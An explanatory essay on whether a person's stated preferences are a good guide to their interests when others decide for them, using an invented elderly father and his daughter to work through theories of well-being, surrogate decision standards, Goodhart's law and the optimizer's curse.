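# Stated preferences and real interests in deciding for others

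## The problem of deciding for someone else

Deciding for another person means making a choice for that person's sake when the consequences fall mainly on them. Parents do it for small children, relatives for unconscious patients, officials for whole populations, and designers of AI assistants for the people who use them. In this report, "the decider" is whoever makes the choice, and "the person" is whoever it is made for. Most deciders begin with the person's stated preference, which is what the person says they want. Asking is easy, and ignoring the answer seems disrespectful. But a stated preference can be a poor guide to the person's interests, meaning what is good for them (philosophers also say "well-being" or "welfare"), and the decider's own opinion about those interests can be an even worse guide.

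In an invented case, Tomas is 81 and lives alone in the house where he brought up his daughter, Ana. He is clear-headed most mornings but confused some evenings. He has left the gas on twice, and he sometimes lays the table for his wife, who died six years ago. He says, on good days and bad, that he wants to stay in his own house. Ana, who arranges his care, could pay for carers to come in, move him into her flat or find him a place in a care home.

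### What Ana could go by

Ana could go by what Tomas says. She could watch what he does and infer his revealed preference, what his choices are taken to show he wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists adopted that idea partly because anyone can observe a choice, while pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure. She could try to work out his informed preference, meaning what he would want if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Or she could go directly by what is good for him. Much of the time all four agree, but any two can conflict.

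Tomas's words can conflict with his choices. He says he wants to be at home, yet he accepts every invitation to Ana's flat and, once there, finds reasons to stay the night. He may have gone off the house, or he may only dislike being alone in it after dark, and his behaviour would be the same either way. His words can also differ from what he would want if he knew more. The only care home he has ever been inside is the one where his mother died, on a ward of twenty beds, and that is the one he pictures when he refuses to move. He has never seen the one near Ana, where an old friend of his has a room and a share of the vegetable garden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a clearer case, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to work as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. What Tomas says he wants can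 also be plainly bad for him, as when he announces at eleven on a January night that he is going to walk to the job he retired from sixteen years ago.

His choices are no safer as a guide. Tomas misses his heart tablets about three days in seven because he thinks he has already taken them. He would take them if he knew he hadn't, so his revealed preference, which suggests he doesn't much want them, differs from his informed one. Even a steady choice need not match the chooser's interests. Tomas takes a sleeping pill every night. It stopped helping him sleep long ago, but a night without it is dreadful. This is close to the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a free and always available drug that gives no pleasure, produces a strong desire for itself every morning and causes severe suffering in anyone who then goes without. The addict gets what he wants every day, but it is hard to see how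 starting the drug has done him any good.

The remaining question is whether a person's informed preferences can conflict with their interests. Suppose Tomas knew everything relevant, thought it over on one of his good mornings, and still chose to stay in a house that makes him lonely, because care home fees would use up the money he means to leave to Ana. On one description, he would be making an informed choice that is worse for him. Someone who thinks a person's good just is whatever they would want with full information may reply that staying is best for Tomas. The standard test of this reply is John Rawls's example of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who is fully aware of her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Whether she is wasting her life depends on what well-being is. Some people think she obviously is. Others think that if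 she really is informed, and not suffering from some neurosis, counting grass is the best life for her.

### Three theories of what is good for Tomas

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, the value of an experience depended on its duration and intensity. J.S. Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of animal comfort. To a hedonist, Ana's question is about how Tomas's days will feel. What he says matters only because he is a fairly good judge of what he enjoys and because thwarting him would upset him. If a care home copied his sitting room so exactly that Tomas believed he had never moved, and he was happy there, a hedonist would say he had lost nothing. Many people balk at that for much the same reason that they balk at Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give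 you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you falsely believed they were real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because we want to do things and not only experience doing them. This is a serious objection, but hedonists can reply that people who value activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure out of them, which explains the intuition against plugging in without granting that it is true.

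Desire theorists hold that a person fares well to the extent that they get what they want. Tomas wants to be in his house, and the replica is not his house, so on this view it is not good for him, however content he is in it. It is hard to say which wants count. If tonight's do, then the midnight walk to work is good for him. A more plausible version considers his life as a whole and gives priority to desires about its general shape, so that his wish of forty years to grow old in that house outweighs one evening's panic. Another version counts only the desires he would have with full information, which deals with the case of the monk. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire theory must still be about desires that people actually have. If Tomas would want the care home once he knew about it, but does not want it now, then moving him there satisfies no desire of his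 and does him no good. Ana would first have to take him to see the place, in the hope that he would come to want it.

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people for reasons other than being pleasant or wanted. Friendship and knowledge are the usual examples. Some of these theorists explain the list by appeal to human nature (a good is whatever perfects it), and others think the list needs no further explanation. On this view, Ana might think that company at the care home would be good for Tomas even if he grumbled about it. Critics find this élitist. One way to soften it is a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits Tomas only if he also enjoys or wants it. Another is to add autonomy to the list. Running his own life would then be part of his good, and moving him against his will would harm him in that respect even if everything else about his days improved. But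 if friendship and autonomy are both on the list, Ana has to weigh them against each other to reach a verdict, and the list doesn't specify their weights.

### Standards for the decider

Even a settled theory of well-being would not be enough for Ana to know what she may do. She could be certain that Tomas would be better off in care and still think it wrong to make him go. Making him go would be paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's wishes for that person's own good. Bypassing includes less open methods, such as falsely telling him that the move is only for a fortnight.

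Medical ethics has two standards for a surrogate, someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen if able. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient, all things considered. Sim and Wrigley (2026), in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, base substituted judgment on respect for autonomy and best interests on beneficence. They add that a patient's best interests must not reduce to the patient's preferences, because the two standards would then be the same. Substituted judgment is also not exactly the same as following an informed preference. For example, if Tomas has turned down sensible advice all his life, a surrogate who applies substituted judgment faithfully will turn it down for him.

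*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) describes the usual order of priority. It starts with any advance directive, meaning instructions the person gave for their care while still competent. Without one, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, and falls back on best interests when little is known about what the patient would want. Surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences correctly about 68% of the time. In practice, UK law combines substituted judgment with best interests, and US states are moving towards best interests. None of this fits Tomas neatly, because Sim and Wrigley assume a patient who can contribute nothing to the decision, and on a good morning Tomas can contribute a great deal.

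### Goodhart's law

Ana cannot observe Tomas's well-being directly, whichever standard she adopts. She has to pursue a measurable proxy instead, such as how often he says he is content, how many nights he has spent in his own bed, or how many times he has fallen. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to become less reliable once someone makes it a target.

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable statistical relationship in British data linking the amount of money people held to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used his work as one argument for giving up its direct limits on bank lending. If demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could control the amount of money by moving rates alone. The new regime began in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had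 broken down for broad money, the Bank's main gauge, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to the new regime itself. Banks now competed so fiercely for deposits that some borrowers could, arguably, profit by depositing their loans straight back. Critics blamed lax policy instead. The relationship held up for narrow money, which was not the Bank's main gauge, and this supports Goodhart's explanation. He saw a similar pattern in other developed countries, where the measure that failed most badly was almost always the one the central bank preferred.

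Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which had invited him, lists the paper as containing the first reference to the law. As he recalled the wording in 1997, whenever a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". Goodhart (2006) gives a milder version, in which the regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Most people know the law from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

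In the early 2000s, the government set a target for general practices in England to offer everyone an appointment within two working days, and from 2004 it paid practices for meeting it. Quick appointments are a sensible sign that patients can see a doctor, but many practices hit the target by refusing to book anything further ahead. A patient who wanted to come in next Thursday had to wait until that week and ring again. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, cite a survey in which 30% of patients said their practice would not book them in three or more working days ahead. Kontopantelis, Roland and Reeves (2010), in *Patient experience of access to primary care*, point out that the change may also have made it harder for patients to keep seeing the same doctor. The Department of Health eventually paid practices for advance booking as well.

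The milder wording of the law is better, because targets can do real good before they go wrong. Bevan and Hood also report that the share of patients spending more than four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Some hospitals gamed the four-hour target too, but Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, think that targets typically bring real improvement at first, with some gaming in addition.

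### Ordinary error and Goodhart effects

Hamblin and Shuker write that a target is often only a proxy which has "hitherto" gone along with the aim. The word "hitherto" separates a Goodhart effect, in which pursuing a proxy breaks its connection with what matters, from an ordinary error, in which the connection never existed. If Tomas refuses the care home because he pictures his mother's ward, his wish was a bad guide before Ana did anything about it. She would go wrong by acting on it even half-heartedly, and the remedy is an afternoon's visit to the home.

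Now suppose Tomas is right that his house is good for him, because there he has the garden, his own kitchen and neighbours who come round for cards. Ana sets out to keep him there. She fits a handrail and pays for a carer in the mornings, and he is better off. But a fall or a fire could still put him in hospital, and from there in a care home, so she also disconnects the cooker, puts a gate on the stairs, locks the garden door and, after a bad winter for flu, stops the card games. Each step makes it more likely that Tomas will stay in his own house, as he asked. By the end he is living in two rooms of it with hardly anyone to talk to. Tomas made no mistake when he said what he wanted. "My own house" was a fair summary of the garden, the kitchen and the cards until Ana began taking those away to keep him there.

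Nobody in this story is gaming anything, as the doctors' practices were. Formal models of proxy failure specify when pursuing a proxy hard is enough to do the damage by itself. Tomas's health has not changed either. If his confusion had grown worse, a wish that suited him at 81 might have failed him at 83 whatever Ana did, but that would be a change of circumstances. It is a Goodhart effect only if the gap opened because she was pursuing the wish.

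Ana's own view of what is good for Tomas can go wrong in the same way. Suppose she puts his safety first and counts his falls. The first few precautions will help him, but the surest way to bring the count to zero is to keep him in a chair all day. If by then she has also stopped taking his complaints at face value because she thinks he is confused, she has lost the easiest way to find out that something is wrong.

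## Is getting what one wants the same as faring well?

Ana could save herself a good deal of worry by simply doing what Tomas asks. There is a short argument for it:

1. A decider should promote the person's good.
2. The person's good consists in having their preferences satisfied.
3. So a decider should satisfy the person's preferences.

The conclusion follows, and few people would dispute the first premise as long as it leaves room for Ana's other duties. The second premise is the constitutive view, which desire theorists hold in some version. A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about. The person doesn't have to feel satisfied, as Fumagalli (2025) explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

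Economists have had practical reasons to like this view. As Hausman and McPherson (2009) describe it in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, economists doing cost-benefit analysis measure welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied, and take what people would pay for something as a sign of how much they prefer it. Hausman (2022) points out in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* that this is attractive because economists could leave each individual to determine what makes him or her better off. An official comparing a bypass with a swimming pool would need only an estimate of what residents would pay for each, not a theory of the good life. Fumagalli notes that some economists use "welfare" merely as a technical term for a person's ranking of the options. That makes the second premise true by definition but weakens the first, because it is no longer obvious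 why anyone should promote welfare in that sense.

### Why paternalism could never help anyone

Suppose the second premise holds without qualification, so that one option is better for Tomas than another if, and only if, he prefers it. Then a decider who overrides his preference makes him worse off than he would have been if she had left him alone. When he sets out at eleven on a January night for the job he retired from, and Ana hides his shoes, on this premise she harms him. This follows however cold it is outside, and even if he got frostbite on the nights when she failed to stop him.

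Whether hiding Tomas's shoes serves some other preference of his, such as keeping all his toes, depends on what a preference is. According to Fumagalli, the philosopher Daniel Hausman takes preferences in welfare economics to be total comparative evaluations, meaning rankings that already account for everything the person thinks relevant. If Tomas prefers the walk in that sense, he has already weighed his toes, however badly, and he has no other preference for Ana to serve.

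Opponents of paternalism shouldn't welcome the result that interference is harmful by definition, because it would make their usual complaint unnecessary. They complain that people know their own interests better than officials or relatives do. That is an empirical claim, which could be true of most people but false of Tomas at eleven at night.

### A man in the path of a truck

The unqualified premise that getting what one wants is the same as faring well runs into trouble when people act on false beliefs. In an example of Hausman's, someone pulls a man from the path of a truck. Suppose the man was running for a bus and hadn't seen the truck. He preferred to keep going, but he was plainly better off being stopped, even though he missed his bus.

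Desire theorists can reasonably reply that the man wanted to stay alive far more than he wanted to catch the bus, so going on would have frustrated his stronger desire. Fumagalli attributes a reply of this kind to the philosopher Chris Heathwood. It can meet the point about total evaluations if one separates preferences that depend on beliefs about the options from those that don't, which Hausman calls "basic". The man's basic preferences were for catching the bus over missing it, and for missing it over being dead. His preference for going on came from these together with his false belief that the road was clear. Desire theorists can also count only informed preferences, here the ones he would have had if he had known about the truck. Hausman and McPherson, who reject the constitutive view, accept that this resolves most of the difficulties that actual preferences raise.

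Both replies allow for paternalism that does some good. They also mean that the decider goes by her reconstruction of what the person believes and how he ranks the outcomes, rather than by what he says or does. That reconstruction is easy in the truck case. It is harder if, for example, Tomas refuses to have a carer in the mornings because, he says, carers steal. If this is false and is his only reason, his basic preferences may well favour having the carer. But he may be citing theft because it sounds more respectable than his real reason, not wanting a stranger to see him undressed. In that case, he would still refuse the carer even if Ana proved to him that the carer was honest.

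### A stranger on a train

Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. They never meet again, and she later succeeds without his ever hearing of it. On the unqualified premise that getting what one wants is the same as faring well, her success makes his life better, which is hard to believe.

A desire theorist can exclude the preference about the stranger's career by counting only preferences about one's own life, but it is hard to say which preferences those are. Ana wants her father to be happy. His happiness is a fact about him, but she spends most of her weekends looking after him, and if her efforts failed, something would have gone badly in her life as well as in his. A theorist who wants to exclude the stranger's career but count her father's happiness has to explain how another person's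 fortunes become part of one's own life. Alternatively, the theorist could count only the preferences that a person knows to be satisfied. This also excludes the stranger's career, but it makes knowing about an event as important as the event itself, and some people became desire theorists to avoid the idea that only what we experience can benefit us.

Fumagalli treats cases like this as contested, and thinks desire theorists may reasonably disagree about them. He adds that people usually know whether they have got what they wanted, that most of what they want concerns their own lives, and that rival theories have contested cases too. He is right about most preferences, but people who decide for others meet many of the exceptions. Tomas doesn't want to spend money on care because he means to leave it to Ana. Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being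 policy?* gives a smaller example, in which a mildly hungry person gives her sandwich to a famished stranger, knowing that she will stay hungry. Since she preferred to do this, the unqualified premise implies that it was best for her. The premise therefore makes willing self-sacrifice impossible, for the same reason that it made helpful paternalism impossible.

This matters to Ana even if she decides to respect her father's wish about the money. She would be wrong to tell herself that he must be better off at home because he chose it, since he wasn't trying to choose what was best for him.

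### A birthday on the roller coaster

People also stop wanting things. The philosopher Richard Brandt described a six-year-old who decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Suppose he wants this very much for some years, but by forty-nine he can't stand heights and would like a quiet dinner. Most people think the boy's wish counts for nothing against the dinner, but it should count for something if satisfying a preference is good for the person who had it.

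A desire theorist can reply that many wishes about the future carry an unspoken condition. Parfit's example is wanting to swim later, when the moon rises, but only if one still wants to swim then. If the boy's wish was conditional in this way, the dinner does not frustrate it. But some people mean their wishes to hold even if they change their minds. A man who is giving up drink may ask his wife not to pour him a whisky at the wedding, whatever he says there.

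A stricter reply is that a preference counts only if the person still has it when it is satisfied. This rules out the roller coaster case and every wish about what happens after one's death, but the preference for whisky of the man at the wedding still counts. Oddly, it also allows deciders to change a person's preferences instead of satisfying them. If Ana criticizes the garden all winter until Tomas no longer cares about it, she can pave it over in the spring without frustrating any preference that counts.

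None of these cases refutes the constitutive view, since a desire theorist can say that well-being consists in satisfying preferences that are informed, concern one's own life and last until they are satisfied. But with these conditions added, the short argument no longer implies that Ana should do what Tomas asks. It implies that she should satisfy the preferences that meet the conditions, and he may never have expressed some of those.

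Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being, even when the preferences are informed, rational and "generally spruced up". The philosopher Richard Kraut similarly argues that a thing is not good for someone simply because they want it, even if they want it reflectively and with the right information. Tomas wants the card games because he enjoys them and likes the company. It seems backwards to say that the company is good for him because he wants it.

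Fumagalli replies that a desire theorist can accept that well-being has many constituents, including company, and still hold that they all owe this status to the person's informed preferences. The constitutive view is therefore compatible with a list of ordinary goods. But the reply doesn't show that the preferences are more fundamental than the goods, and I think Kraut has the stronger case on that question, though a committed desire theorist will see little reason to agree.

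### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson keep the economists' practice of using preferences to measure welfare, but give up the premise that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. On their evidential view, preferences are fallible evidence of what is good for people, and are reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Similarly, chest pain is evidence of heart disease but not the disease itself, and it is good evidence in a sixty-year-old smoker but poor evidence in someone who spent yesterday moving a piano.

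Hersch states the conditions as three assumptions: people have true beliefs about their options, they are competent to judge what contributes to their well-being, and their choices aim at it. The man running for the bus had a false belief. The woman with the sandwich wasn't aiming at her own good, and neither is a smoker who knows the risks and thinks she would be better off stopping, but lights another cigarette out of weakness of will. Because the evidential view is not itself a theory of well-being, it gives the expected answer in each case without having to adjust one. A hedonist can treat Tomas's preferences as evidence of what he will enjoy, and an objective list theorist as evidence of which friendships are worth the bus fare.

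In practice the two views often recommend the same thing. Suppose Tomas would rather have soup than stew. He knows what both taste like and he is the one eating, so on either view Ana should give him soup. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, groups the two views as preference-based approaches because both aim to justify inferring people's well-being from their preferences.

Getting what one wants differs from faring well when preferences are not good evidence of welfare. *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (Hausman 2012) concludes that in such cases there is little reason to satisfy them. That conclusion concerns economic policy, and it seems too strong as advice to a family. Suppose Tomas insists on wearing his wool suit to a wedding in July, misjudging how hot he will be. Ana still has a reason to let him wear it, because it is his suit. But on the evidential view, she can't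 cite his insistence as proof that he will be comfortable.

The conditions also often don't all hold. Fumagalli points out that Hausman has acknowledged this, and takes it as a limit on how much the evidential view can do. It is a limit, but a decider who knows that her evidence is poor is better placed than one who treats getting what one wants as faring well by definition.

### How would anyone know that the evidence is good?

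We can test a thermometer on something whose temperature we already know, but it is less clear what Ana could check her father's preferences against. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the evidential strategy does not yet fully solve the problem it was meant to solve. Fumagalli, citing Sarch, argues that it is hard to establish whether preferences are reliable evidence of welfare without relying on a particular theory of welfare. For a hedonist, people are good judges of their own interests if they can predict what they will enjoy, while an objective list theorist would want them to recognise the value of knowledge and friendship. Many people are good at predicting what they will enjoy but bad at recognising what is valuable, or the reverse.

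Hausman answers that we can rely on platitudes. Everyone knows that enjoyment generally makes a life better and illness makes it worse, and we can know this without first settling what well-being is. Economists can use such knowledge to tell when people are likely to be judging well.

Hersch raises the worry that if we can learn from platitudes what is good for people, there seems to be no need to consult their preferences. He suggests a more charitable reading, on which we use platitudes to check people's judgment in easy cases so that we can rely on it in harder ones. No platitude settles whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, or whether health insurance should be compulsory. Ana could take this approach with Tomas. She can see that he chooses sensibly about food, doctors and the weather, so she trusts him about which of the neighbours is good company, which she cannot check.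 How far she should extend that trust is a matter of judgment, since how well a person chooses can vary with the time of day.

Hersch's main objection is that the platitudes support too many kinds of evidence. They suggest that people can often say how satisfied they are with their lives, so life satisfaction surveys can be evidence of well-being too. The platitudes can also show when survey answers are unreliable. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a photocopier reported much greater happiness with their lives as a whole, and it is a platitude that a dime doesn't improve anyone's life by much. But when two measures pass this sort of check and still disagree, the platitudes give no reason to prefer one of them.

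His best example is a 1996 study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. Patients reported their pain during the procedure. Their later preferences barely correlated with how long it had lasted (0.03), but correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain over the last three minutes. So patients can prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if the pain eases toward the end. A doctor could give them what they prefer by leaving the instrument in for a few extra minutes of mild pain. Whether this would be good for them depends on whether one judges by their preference or by their total pain, and agreeing that pain is bad doesn't settle which to use.

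Richard Easterlin argued that rising national income increases reported happiness much less than comparisons of rich and poor people within a country would suggest. Other economists dispute his finding. If he is right, a government that judges how well people are faring by their income will value economic growth quite differently from one that judges by reported happiness.

In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch argues that no account has met all three requirements for guiding policy on well-being: being about well-being as a whole, giving useful guidance and not relying on any substantive theory. He would give up the third. As a compromise, he would treat well-being, for policy purposes, as endorsed veridical experiences, meaning experiences that the person endorses and that are of things really happening. Tomas's experience in the replica of his sitting room would fail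 this test, however happy he was, because he wouldn't really be at home.

Hersch concedes that a minister of health may not need an account of well-being as a whole, but thinks that a prime minister dividing a budget between health and education does. Ana is more like the prime minister, since she has to weigh her father's safety against his company and his independence. But unlike either official, she can talk to the person she is deciding for. If two measures of how Tomas is faring conflict, she can ask him why, while an official comparing measures for a population has only the two numbers. A doctor could likewise explain to a patient how the last few minutes of a procedure affect her memory of it, and ask again which version she would like. Some conflicts will remain after these conversations, but probably fewer than remain in the statistics.

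A defender of the evidential view can also point out that the constitutive view has the same difficulty. Fumagalli accepts that attempts to work out people's informed preferences typically depend on evaluative assumptions about welfare. So Sarch and Hersch are right that deciders still need opinions about what is good for people under the evidential view, but this is no reason to return to the constitutive view, under which they need such opinions too.

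### When the decision changes the preference

Evidence of any kind is harder to use if the decision changes it. In 2007 the city of Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing its centre to cars. Many people protested, but approval was high once the closure was in place. Perhaps residents had expected the shops to fail and then saw that they hadn't, in which case the later preference was better informed and deserves more weight. But perhaps people prefer whatever arrangement they are living with. Then closing the streets would have been wrong by the preferences of the year before and right by those of the year after, and reopening them would have reversed the judgment again.

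With small decisions, one can often see which preference fits better with the rest of what the person cares about. If Tomas asks for cake when there is cake on the table and for fruit when there isn't, and he is annoyed with himself every time he eats the cake, Ana has grounds for leaving it in the cupboard. Moving to a care home is harder to judge this way because it could change how much he values quiet, company and looking after himself. Ana would need those attitudes to stay the same in order to use them to choose between his preferences before and after the move.

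The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a cautious rule, which Fumagalli defends. One option is unambiguously better for a person than another if they never choose the other when both are available. If their choice varies with circumstances that don't bear on their welfare, it is indeterminate which option is better, unless one of the choices was a demonstrable mistake. The rule often gives a range of values for an option instead of a single one. Suppose that a new kind of boiler has an even chance of saving a household £600 or costing it £400. Before the law requires one, the household sees a gamble and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, so it values the boiler at half of £600 minus half of £800, or minus £100. Once every house has one, it weighs losses and gains equally and values the boiler at half of £600 minus half of £400, or plus £100. Its preferences don't show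 whether the law would benefit the household.

A recent proposal combines such ranges with the evidential view. If preferences are only evidence, a decider whose preference evidence runs from minus £100 to plus £100 can use other evidence, such as a trial comparing the health and comfort of households with and without the boiler, to settle on a figure within the range. She should not go outside it, however good the other evidence looks. This limit draws on Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius, who hold, as Hersch reports, that policies for people's well-being must be justifiable from the point of view of the people they are meant to benefit.

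This is a sensible way to handle boilers, but the decider may be able to widen the range. If Ana may count what Tomas would prefer after six months in a locked flat with nobody else to talk to, then nearly anything could fall within it, because people can get used to a great deal. She has to exclude such circumstances, but she can't do so on the ground that he would be misinformed, since he might know exactly what was going on. She would have to say that they are bad circumstances for forming a preference, which requires some view of what is good for him.

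### Where Goodhart's law comes in

Suppose the constitutive view is right, and Tomas's good consists in the satisfaction of his preferences. Ana still has only his words and behaviour to go on, and these can become less reliable evidence of his preferences the harder she tries to satisfy them. She asks him every evening whether he is happy at home. At first he answers truthfully. After a few weeks he notices that she sleeps badly when he complains, so he says that everything is fine, whether or not it is.

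On the evidential view there is a second gap, between what Tomas wants and what is good for him, and it can exist even if he is candid and Ana understands him perfectly. Most days he would rather Ana did the shopping, cooked lunch and carried the washing upstairs. At first this preference is good evidence of what is good for him, because he is tired and has more energy for cards when she helps. So she does it all every day, and after a year he is too weak to do any of it himself and prefers her to do it more strongly than ever. A desire theorist can object only if Tomas would have wanted something else had he foreseen this. On the evidential view, his preference stopped being a good guide to his interests because Ana acted on it every time.

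## Why pursuing stated wishes harder can do harm

Goodhart effects like the one Ana produced by always doing the shopping can arise in several ways. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their set-up, the decider accepts only options that score above some threshold on the proxy, which for Ana is how strongly Tomas says he wants something. The higher she sets the threshold, the harder she pursues the proxy.

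### Four ways for a wish to stop being a good guide

A noisy proxy is enough to produce regressional effects. Suppose Ana asks Tomas to rate some possible Sunday outings out of ten. His rating of the boat museum reflects how much he would enjoy it, but also chance details, such as whether the boat in the leaflet looks like his brother's. The outing with the highest rating is probably a good one, but chance details probably also raised its rating, so Ana should expect it to be somewhat less good than its rating. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure.

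Extremal effects come from pursuing a wish beyond the cases in which it was a good guide. Tomas says he wants the house warmer. Ana turns the heating up from 16 degrees to 18, then to 20, and each time he is more comfortable. His hands are always cold, so he keeps asking, and the rule that warmer is better fits everything she has seen. At 29 degrees he is dizzy and dehydrated. Ana's rule was a simplification that was nearly right over the range she knew. In other cases, the relationship itself changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

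*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, relates the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. With a record of past outings, Ana could work out how far to discount Tomas's ratings. But she could not have learned what happens at 29 degrees from any record of a house at 16 to 20.

In the causal variant, the decider's own action breaks the connection between stated wishes and real interests. Tomas asks to go out on days when he has slept well, and he enjoys going out on those days. Ana notices that outings go well when he asks for them, so she starts talking them up at breakfast until he asks. Now he also asks after bad nights, and comes home exhausted. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' grades, which doesn't help them learn and makes the grades useless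 as a measure of learning. The decider can cause this without having misunderstood anything beforehand. Someone who uses an accurate map of wind speeds to place windmills may find, after building a great many, that the windmills have slowed the wind.

The adversarial variant involves another person with different goals. Tomas's nephew would like to live rent-free. Once he learns that Ana will do whatever her father asks, he has a reason to drop in and remark on how big the house is for one person, and within a month Tomas is asking for a lodger. Sometimes the decider creates the incentive herself. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. If Ana acts only on her father's most forceful complaints, he will learn, without any ill will, to make all of them forcefully, and she will no longer be able to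 tell which ones matter.

These effects often occur together, but they do not make every proxy harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real goal, because the result depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Regressional effects alone, for example, usually leave the person better off.

### The best of a hundred arrangements

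Suppose Ana draws up 100 possible arrangements for her father's care, with different carers, rooms and timetables, and he reports how much he would like each one. His report is R = V + E, where V is how good the arrangement would really be for him and E is the error in his report. Suppose also that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so half of the variation in his reports comes from error. Ana chooses the arrangement with the highest R.

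The variances of V and E add, so R has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 reports averages about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Since V and E vary equally, on average half of any report is true value and half is error, so the arrangement Ana chooses has an expected true value of about 1.77.

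Ana was hoping for 3.55 and gets 1.77, so she is disappointed. But Tomas has done well, because an arrangement picked at random would have had an expected value of 0, and one worth 1.77 is better than about 96% of them. Searching through more arrangements increases Ana's disappointment and her father's gain equally. With only ten to choose from, the expected report is 2.18 and the expected true value is 1.09, while with 10,000 the figures are 5.45 and 2.72.

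Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, study this kind of disappointment in business decisions. In their simplest example, three projects are each worth zero, and an analyst's unbiased estimates of them have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that project expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment is smaller when the true values lie further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to the paper. They recommend Bayesian methods, in which the analyst moves each estimate towards what she would have expected beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further.

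For Ana this means halving every report. Halving removes her disappointment but doesn't change her choice, because the reports stay in the same order. The correction can change her choice when some reports are more reliable than others. Suppose Tomas gives 2.4 to moving into Ana's flat, where he has often stayed, and 3 to a seaside apartment he has seen only in a brochure. If the error variance is 0.25 for the flat and 1 for the apartment, the best estimates of their true values are 2.4 ÷ 1.25 = 1.92 and 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. Ana should expect the flat to be better for him, even though he said he would prefer the apartment.

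The same arithmetic applies if Ana ignores the reports and goes by her own opinion of what is good for him. She will tend to choose an arrangement she has overrated. If her errors have a standard deviation of 2 where his have 1, the arrangement she likes best out of 100 has an expected true value of only 1.12. She would do better to let him choose, since going by his reports alone gives 1.77. If their errors are independent, she would do best to combine the two opinions, giving his four times the weight of hers, but this raises the expected true value only to 1.87.

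### Errors that are occasionally enormous

These reassuring figures depend on normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large. Errors can instead be heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error greater than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that such errors can wipe out the gain. They suppose that the decider accepts only options whose report exceeds a threshold, then raise that threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options, so Tomas would do no better than if Ana had picked an arrangement at random. If the errors have thin enough tails and there is no ceiling on true value, the expected true value rises without limit.

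Suppose Tomas gives some arrangement a 10. If his errors are normally distributed, the best guess is that the arrangement is worth 5 and he overrated it by 5. But only about one in 3.5 million arrangements is truly worth 5 or more. If errors of 10 or more occur even once in ten thousand ratings, nearly every arrangement he rates 10 is an ordinary one that he greatly overrated. Ana then learns a good deal about his error from the rating, but hardly anything about the arrangement.

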